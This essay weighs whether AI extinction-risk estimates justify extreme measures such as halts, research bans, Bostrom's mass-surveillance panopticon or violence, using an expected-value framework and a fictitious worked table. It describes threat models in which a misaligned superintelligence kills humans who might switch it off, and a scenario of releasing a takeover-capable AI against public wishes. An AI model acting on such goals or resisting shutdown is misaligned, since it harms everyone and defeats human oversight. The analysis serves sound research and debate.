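# Do extreme measures follow from taking AI extinction risk seriously?

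## The question, the risk estimates and the measures in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent dictatorship would be such a loss, and some proposed remedies for the risk could help to bring one about. Writers on the subject call an irreversible state of affairs lock-in. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about these questions for years with little public attention, until September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views within the week.

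Some people who take AI extinction risk seriously want a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Some arguments about dangerous technology in general go further and lead to mass surveillance or world policing. Critics say that high estimates of the risk lead to such measures, and they count this against the estimates or the people who make them. The question is whether the critics are right that extreme measures follow from a given estimate of the danger. An extreme measure here means one that would restrict liberty, research or national sovereignty far more than ordinary regulation does.

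### Why superintelligence might kill everyone

The fear mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field of thought. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that progress has no obvious reason to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add processors far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull, and an AI that is good at AI research can help to build its own successor. Such a system would very likely pursue goals, because completing a long and difficult task requires steering towards an outcome. Its goals would very likely be the wrong ones, because developers do not know how to give an AI exactly the aims they intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, and humans, as New Humanist puts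 it, "could be both". On this account, people would die because the AI has a use for what they need to live on, or because they might switch it off, even if nobody had programmed it to be malicious. Many scientists reject the argument. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, rates the danger below that of an asteroid strike.

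### What each number is an estimate of

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call it p(doom). The best-known estimates look alike but cover different events, periods and conditions.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's neural networks, has given several estimates of the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him as giving "a 10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" and, in April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%". In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a not unreasonable guess and 1% a silly one, though nobody knows how to arrive at a good estimate, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. A month later he gave the *Guardian* a figure of 10–20% over the coming decades, as reported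 in 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and compared the risk to getting into a car with a one-in-ten chance of rolling over, which nobody would do.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton's own account supports Huang at least partly, since the figure is a judgement that isn't based on a model or a record of past cases. It shows that Hinton thinks the danger is neither negligible nor close to certain, but it isn't precise enough to support an argument that works at 10% and fails at 5%.

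Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often said to put the chance of doom at 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when he was asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The question was about the destruction of humanity, but things going badly is a wider category, and he did not say how much wider. An earlier estimate of his, 10–25%, was for AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in New Humanist, which could also include many outcomes short of extinction.

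Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI's aims match human intentions), was more definite. A few hours after Coxon's resignation, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He rated the risk from existing models as low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is his own and not his employer's. Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower event than Amodei's and a shorter period than most estimates do, so it is arguably more alarming than Amodei's even though the percentage is smaller.

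Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage but says, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." The institute adds a condition, saying the "expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. In these statements, neither Yudkowsky nor the institute forecasts whether anyone will build it.

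New Humanist reports that a broader sample of AI experts, surveyed in 2023, gave a median probability of 5% that superintelligence, if it arrives, would cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment within 100 years. About half the experts answered 5% or lower, but many who do not think of themselves as alarmists still gave probabilities high enough to ground an aircraft.

It is easy to confuse a forecast of extinction with a conditional claim about what superintelligence would do if built. Leaving aside disasters from lesser AI, the chance of extinction by some date is the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if built. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence is 12% likely within the decade and 90% likely to be fatal, while another thinks it is 90% likely and 12% likely to be fatal. Both will report a p(doom) of about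 11%, but they have good reason to disagree about a ban, because the first thinks superintelligence would very likely kill everyone and the second thinks it would probably turn out well.

An estimate may also already include a guess about policy. New Humanist reports that one of Hinton's figures, 10% within 30 years, applies if governments do not regulate AI strongly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, estimating what a measure would achieve requires two figures, one with the measure and one without, rather than a single p(doom).

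### The measures

The proposals in dispute run roughly from the least drastic to the most:

1. A limit on the largest training runs. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A law or treaty would forbid runs above some number of FLOP, or require a permit for them. Smaller models and existing ones would carry on. Depending on where the number sits, this may be no more than ordinary regulation.
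2. A worldwide halt: an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Its supporters want it worldwide because of the race dynamic, in which each competitor cuts safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. It would need verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.
3. A ban on some research and publication. Better algorithms let a developer do more with less compute, so a limit on hardware alone loses its grip over time. A ban of this kind would reach ideas as well as machines, and would make some papers illegal to write.
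4. Surveillance of whole populations. The watching would extend from data centres to everybody, on the theory that a technology may become cheap enough for a small group to destroy the world with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out this scenario in 2019, for dangerous technologies in general.
5. A world authority with armed force, able to inspect states and to compel those that refuse.
6. Private violence: sabotage of laboratories, or attacks on the people who work in them, by individuals with no legal authority at all. It would touch fewer people than surveillance would. It stands last because it dispenses with law altogether.

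These proposals are separate and have different supporters, and the halt itself comes in several versions. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants laboratories to stop training new frontier models (the most capable ones) at once while the United States negotiates with China, according to Common Dreams. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety startup, supports a "temporary, global pause". An advocacy group named Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). None of these people is asking for a world police force, and none has called for violence. Bostrom, who made the best-known argument about surveillance, is hopeful about the technology that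 the others want to stop. He told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", and that any really great future must sooner or later pass through it.

People who are more worried about AI also don't reliably favor more drastic measures. Amodei, whose risk estimate is 25%, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants it to go more slowly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Häggström agrees with Amodei that the danger exists, but advises stopping the car.

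Critics can grant all of this and still suspect that the milder measures on the list will lead to the more extreme ones. They may expect developers to evade a limit on training runs, so that governments will have to forbid research and then watch everyone who might be doing it. That may be so, but it is a prediction about enforcement. It depends on how easily a developer can hide a training run and how much compute a dangerous one needs, neither of which p(doom) measures.

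### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that the measure follows logically from the risk estimate, so that anyone who accepts the estimate and rejects the measure contradicts themselves. But the measure follows only if we also assume that it would lower the risk, that it would not do comparable harm, and that nothing milder would be enough. Amodei can consistently accept a high estimate, 25%, and reject a pause because he adds different premises: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Those premises may be false, but disputing them does not require disputing his estimate.

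A different claim is that estimates of extinction risk tend to push people towards extreme measures. This is a matter of psychology and politics, and can be tested by looking at what frightened people and governments do. New Humanist makes this claim, warning that fear "can harden law into tyranny, as democracies reach for emergency powers". It could be true even if every argument from extinction risk to surveillance were invalid, since frightened people accept invalid arguments. The institutions New Humanist examines are mild so far. The findings of the British and American safety institutes bind nobody, and New Humanist's main criticism of the European AI Act is that the Act has no expiry clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a later and harsher example, a bill to ban superintelligence. It carries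 prison terms of up to 20 years and gives a new department complete access to laboratories' premises and systems. The bill is some evidence of such a push, though it targets companies and their staff rather than the general population.

If the push is real, it is a reason to publicise estimates carefully and to write laws with expiry dates, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

The remaining claim, that the estimate must be wrong because the measure would be terrible, fails on its own. An asteroid does not become less likely to hit a city because evacuating the city would be ruinous. The claim seems stronger when combined with the logical one, because if the estimate implies the measure and the measure is indefensible, something in the argument must be false. But the false part may be the premise that the measure would work, or that nothing milder would be enough, in which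 case the argument gives no reason to doubt the estimate.

Critics also question motives. Axios notes that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing because it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven regulation, has a financial interest too, having invested in several AI companies. Such suspicions are a good reason to look for estimates from people with less at stake, but they don't justify setting the probability at zero. Huang makes a better objection. He says the number lacks evidence, which would matter even if the remedy had no drawbacks.

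### Where the politics stands in December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, but AP reports that the leading proposals are milder. They would set safety standards and require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and there is no consensus yet on which of them could pass. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast", which is consistent with wanting either slower development or a halt. President Trump, who can veto whatever Congress passes, opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His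 administration now also calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the phrase in an official American statement may not mean what researchers mean by it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the agreement does not change the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

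## Setting out the argument from risk to measure, with numbers

An argument for an extreme measure needs five premises, and the risk estimate is only one of them:

1. Without the measure, AI will cause human extinction with probability p.
2. The measure removes a share r of that risk.
3. The measure has drawbacks: a probability q of causing a separate disaster with badness t, on a scale where extinction counts as 1, and ordinary costs c on the same scale.
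4. No milder measure does better.
5. No moral limit forbids the measure.

Ordinary costs are those certain to occur, such as lost income, slower medical research and temporary restrictions on liberty. The separate disaster might be a war over enforcement or a permanent tyranny. A c of 0.005 means the ordinary costs together are half a percent as bad as extinction.

As an approximation, the measure beats doing nothing only if

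p × r > q × t + c

The left side is the extinction risk that the measure removes, and the right side is the measure's expected harm. The right side is slightly too high because it also counts cases in which the measure leads to a tyranny and AI then kills everyone anyway. If a halt lasts ten years and developers then build the same system with the same flaws, r is close to zero because the halt has only postponed the risk.

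### A worked example

The numbers in this table are fictitious and describe no actual proposal.

| | Drastic measure | Milder measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed (r) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a separate disaster (q) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Badness of that disaster (t) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary costs (c) | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Expected harm (q × t + c) | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Beats doing nothing if p is above | 0.15 | 0.03 |

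The drastic measure removes more risk than the milder one but also does more harm. Its extra benefit is 0.1 × p and its extra harm is 0.039, so it is the better choice only if p is above 39%. The milder measure is best when p is between 3% and 39%, although from 15% upwards the drastic one is also better than nothing. Between 15% and 39%, an advocate can easily go wrong by showing that the drastic measure is better than inaction and concluding that governments should adopt it.

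With these numbers, the milder measure is the better choice throughout Hinton's range of 10–20%. It is also better at Amodei's 25%, even if we take that figure to refer entirely to extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is high enough to rule out doing nothing, but it has no upper limit, so it doesn't settle which measure to take.

Now suppose that the drastic measure removes only 2% of the risk, because most developers evade it. Even at p = 0.9, it removes 0.018 of risk and does 0.045 of harm. The two would be equal only at p = 2.25, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so no value of p could justify the measure.

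The formula multiplies p by r, so in that sense they matter equally. But p is the same for every measure being considered, while r varies.

r could also be negative. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers, and an exemption for national security might push it from civilian laboratories into military ones. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in progress afterwards. If effects like these outweigh the benefits, a higher p is a reason against the measure.

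The other premises matter too. If the drastic measure's chance of causing a disaster is 1% rather than 5%, it beats doing nothing once p is above about 4%. If the chance is 20%, p must be above 55%. If the milder measure could remove 27% of the risk instead of 20%, the drastic one would not be the better choice at any value of p. The ordinary costs matter least in this example, since doubling them only raises the drastic measure's threshold from 15% to about 17%, but that depends on how bad extinction is compared with ordinary losses.

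### How much extinction counts

If extinction counts only as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, a c of 0.005 is equivalent to 40 million deaths. Bostrom counted far more people in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If humanity never leaves Earth, but a billion people live on it at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the probability of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) saves 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom called this scenario conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers.

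On this way of counting, a measure certain to kill 40 million people does more good than harm if it lowers the risk of extinction by that millionth of a percentage point. Almost any present harm becomes negligible, including harms that most people would consider atrocities.

A tyranny that never ends, however, would also spoil those future lives, so q × t does not shrink with c. In the worked example, setting c to zero lowers the drastic measure's threshold for beating inaction from 15% to about 13%, and for beating the milder measure from 39% to 36%. Someone who cares above all about the distant future therefore has little reason to worry about the economic cost of a halt, but strong reason to worry that enforcing it could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

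In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) doubts that the stakes are so large. He grants for the sake of argument that only consequences matter and that more happy lives are better, but questions the arithmetic. Bostrom's hundred million lives depend on humanity surviving for ten million centuries, and the danger recurs in each of them. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who work on existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century. A minute reduction in the total risk would therefore require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about a hundred thousand, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can do much about.

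If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. In Bostrom's scenario, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save about fifty lives in expectation. Thorstad makes the same correction to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. On one of their models, the correction raises the cost per year of life saved from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. He puts the comparable cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

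Oddly, this means that reducing one danger is worth less the more other dangers there are, because something else will probably kill the survivors. Defenders of the large numbers reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a permanently low level. Superintelligence might lower it, since Bostrom thinks that an aligned one could protect humanity from other threats. The stakes would then be enormous again, but this depends on an untestable forecast about thousands of centuries, which seems a poor foundation for a measure that would certainly do harm now. People can still find AI risk serious without considering the distant future, since a 10% chance of killing everyone alive means 800 million expected deaths.

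### Tiny probabilities and moral limits

Even if the stakes are as large as Bostrom thinks, it is unclear whether they should outweigh everything else. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a large enough value can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Suppose a stranger offers to create a trillion trillion happy lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a billion billion that he can do it, the expected gain is a million lives, and by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities fanaticism, and many consider it a sign that something is wrong with expected value theory.

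One remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Thorstad also mentions aversion to risk and to gambles with unknown odds. These remedies have their own problems. For example, any cutoff for ignoring small probabilities is arbitrary, and a person who ignored every tiny probability would never vote, though many votes together decide an election.

This applies to p × r, the difference a measure makes. It is no reason to ignore a 10% risk of extinction, since 10% is not a tiny probability. But arguing for a terrible act because it has one chance in a billion of saving the world is fanatical, even when the danger itself is quite likely.

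The premise about moral limits can't be turned into another number. If we included a violation of rights in c, a large enough future would outweigh it and the right would protect nobody. People who think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs usually think there are things we may not do to a person, even for a better total.

A few philosophers hold that such limits are absolute. Others take the more moderate view that the limits can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and extinction is the obvious candidate for an exception. But an exception for an act that would certainly prevent extinction doesn't obviously cover an act that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9%. Some philosophers also deny that tiny improvements in the prospects of billions of people can together justify imposing a grave harm on one. I know of no settled theory of how rights work under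 this kind of uncertainty, so someone who accepts the rest of the argument can reasonably reject its conclusion.

Such limits also apply to AI developers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for that of a solid majority of the world's population. A critic who rejects surveillance because it overrides people's rights should explain why a company may expose the same people to a risk of death without asking them.

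### How the same reasoning can favour haste

Doing nothing has costs too, and with other assumptions about whose lives count, the arithmetic supports building superintelligence quickly. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who will die before long without it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

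(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

Bostrom also models delaying launch while safety research lowers the risk. In most cases the best delay is a few years at most. For many settings he favours moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest when they can study the actual system. In his model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a less dramatic result in the same direction, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

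Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. Over ten years that comes to about 620 million deaths, or 8% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented them all, and we count only deaths, then c is about 0.08 for a ten-year halt. The drastic measure in the worked example would then need a p of 39%, instead of 15%, to beat doing nothing.

Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly their own wellbeing, although many people care about future generations and would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He seems right about what many people want, though he offers no survey as evidence. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but that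 this work "might never get done". In 2003 he had shown that if all future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. His earlier and later arguments support opposite conclusions about delay largely because they count different people.

Counting everyone who might ever live doesn't guarantee caution either. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examines total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs turn out to be sentient and can enjoy more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, a total utilitarian has a reason to give them nearly all resources. Human extinction would then no longer count as 1 on the scale of badness, and might even count as a gain if happy AIs filled the cosmos afterwards. Hendrycks worries that if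 the public voted to keep humans in control, a utilitarian at an AI company might still release an AI capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction in order to increase total wellbeing.

Hendrycks' evidence that this could happen is thin. He lists personal ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant replies that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even a person who wants a future of happy AIs should want to solve alignment first. That rebuts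 the case for racing ahead carelessly, but it doesn't address Hendrycks' deeper point that a total utilitarian has no basic commitment to human survival.

### Whether a terrible conclusion refutes a belief

Another participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* complains that Hendrycks assumes utilitarianism is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. The participant points out that slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of impartiality.

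The complaint is about the common argument that a belief is false because it would justify terrible acts. When the belief is about a fact, such as whether an asteroid will hit a city, this argument is a fallacy known as an appeal to consequences.

Moral principles are different, because if one implies that we should let AIs replace humanity, the wrongness of doing so is at least some evidence against it. Philosophers routinely test moral theories this way. The example of the slave owners shows that such judgements can be self-serving, so we should check whether we would still make them if we had nothing to lose. But Hendrycks doesn't commit a fallacy merely by rejecting a moral theory because of what it would permit.

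So if the argument for an extreme measure leads to an atrocity, that is a good reason to reconsider the claim that no moral limit applies, or the assumption that only totals matter, but not to lower p.

A weaker argument for caution still holds. Someone who is 90% sure of each of an argument's five premises, and whose errors would be unrelated, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. That is enough to justify trying a slightly better safety test, but not nearly enough to justify doing something terrible and irreversible. Also, when a thousand people consider an act that any one of them could carry out alone, the person who goes ahead will probably be someone who overestimates how much good it would do. This is a reason to leave drastic decisions to institutions where other people can check the reasoning, and it applies to launching a superintelligence as much as to stopping one.

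### When the precaution is itself dangerous

Advocates of a halt often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its weak form is that uncertainty about a grave danger does not justify ignoring the danger. The strong form forbids anyone to do something potentially disastrous until they have shown that it is safe.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that the principle applies to AI because nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. He writes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an AI beyond human control. Perfect coordination would also make enforcement unnecessary, but Bengio recognises that real companies and countries have conflicting interests. Somebody would therefore have to compel the unwilling, and much of the danger of a halt comes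 from that compulsion. The harms Bostrom lists include a conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating, and a strong control apparatus that pushes the future towards totalitarianism.

The strong form of the principle then forbids too much. It rules out both allowing AI development to continue and building a worldwide enforcement system to stop it, because nobody has shown that either superintelligence or such a system is safe.

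Some people would choose whichever option has the least bad worst case, regardless of probabilities. This rule doesn't favour the drastic measure in the worked example either, because the measure leaves 70% of the risk in place, so the worst case is extinction with or without it.

The weak form avoids these problems but doesn't show which measure to take. Bengio says a rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons of each option, which again requires estimating r, q, t and c. He thinks doubling life expectancy quickly would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. On Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the years people have left would be worth any risk of death below 50%. The two disagree about what is worth risking, and a better estimate of p would not settle that.

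Precaution can still help when both options are dangerous, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A measure that expires unless legislators renew it is easier to correct than one that nobody can repeal, provided that it does expire. Bostrom lists the danger that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban. In one of his models, developers test a system repeatedly as safety research improves it, launching sooner if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. This works better than fixing a launch date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test fails.

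## Whether the risk calls for mass surveillance: Bostrom's vulnerable world

AI plays only a small part in the best-known argument for mass surveillance, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back either, because technologies can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

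Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make a bomb. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the secret. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Governments could ban glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities, and that the authorities would respond with paid informants, raids on homes and summary executions. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight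 civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to build another bomb.

This may sound far-fetched, as the real atomic bomb once did. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, predicted that the bomb would never go off.

### The hypothesis in its exact form

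Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent lesser catastrophes.

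The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
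- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power and status, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by changing one or more of these features, and a period of vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable defence.

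A high p(doom) lends the hypothesis some support, since AI could be the black ball. But it doesn't show that individuals will be able to cause the disaster, and that is the case in which mass surveillance matters most. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the disaster happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual will devastate civilization with it | The easy atomic bomb |
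| 2a | A few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes nearly unharmed |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people who would have cooperated to avoid it go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

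The danger of the easy-destruction type depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm one use does. If a small team needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

The danger of a hidden flaw also has some historical precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, the test would have ended human history. Before a test in 1954, they calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

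### Why bans and persuasion are not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively. He thinks only the last two could offer general protection against "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

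Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing down especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time but offers no lasting protection if attack remains easier than defence. His objection to stopping technology in general doesn't rule out a halt to frontier AI, because that would let most of science continue.

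Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from technologies that make destruction too easy. Bostrom suggests that even a campaign that halved the number of people willing to destroy civilization would remove only about 5–10% of this risk. This is because nobody knows how many such people it would take to destroy civilization with a new technology. Suppose the number needed is anywhere from one to a million, and is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Halving the number of willing people lowers that number by about 0.3 of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so it makes a difference in 0.3/6, or 5%, of cases. If the range covers three steps, the figure is 10%.

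Persuasion would be more useful when only a few governments have the dangerous technology. Bostrom notes that an arms race would be much less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

He also considers secrecy, controls on materials, and deterring attackers by making them more likely to get caught. These can help against particular dangers, but other scientists may rediscover a secret, the materials may already be everywhere, and some people don't care whether they get caught. That leaves policing and global governance, which address different threats. A state that watches its citizens closely can stop them from building bombs, but this surveillance doesn't stop the state itself from striking first. Bostrom notes that stronger control over citizens may even have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones relied on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda.

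Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to prevent its citizens from doing so. Bostrom writes that a single state's refusal would be unacceptable, even if its constitution guaranteed a right to privacy.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. An AI examines the recordings in real time, classifying the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and can question the wearer through the tag, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only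 where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse of the system. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom calculates that the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He thinks it might even save money by reducing crime. But he assumes this future cost rather than deriving it from equipment prices, and the budget is tight. With one officer for every thousand people, $140,000 a year would have to pay for the officer and a thousand people's cameras, data and computing, and the AI would have to do almost all the watching.

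Reliability is a harder problem than cost, because surveillance is least dependable against the technologies that seem to justify it most. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose all 8,000 tried to use a black-ball technology and the system stopped 99.9% of them, leaving eight who succeeded. If each destroyed one city, civilization would survive, and the system would have removed nearly all of the risk. But if any one of them could kill everybody, missing eight would be as bad as missing all 8,000, and r, the share of the risk removed, would be close to zero.

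The AI would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each real plotter. Officers could clear most of them, but only by looking closely into their lives. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

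Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. A government might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on. Safeguards could include requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing officials only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. Such designs might protect privacy from a curious official, but a government that controlled the system could change the design.

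### What Bostrom concludes, and whether his critics misread him

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a "pro tanto reason", meaning one that may be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

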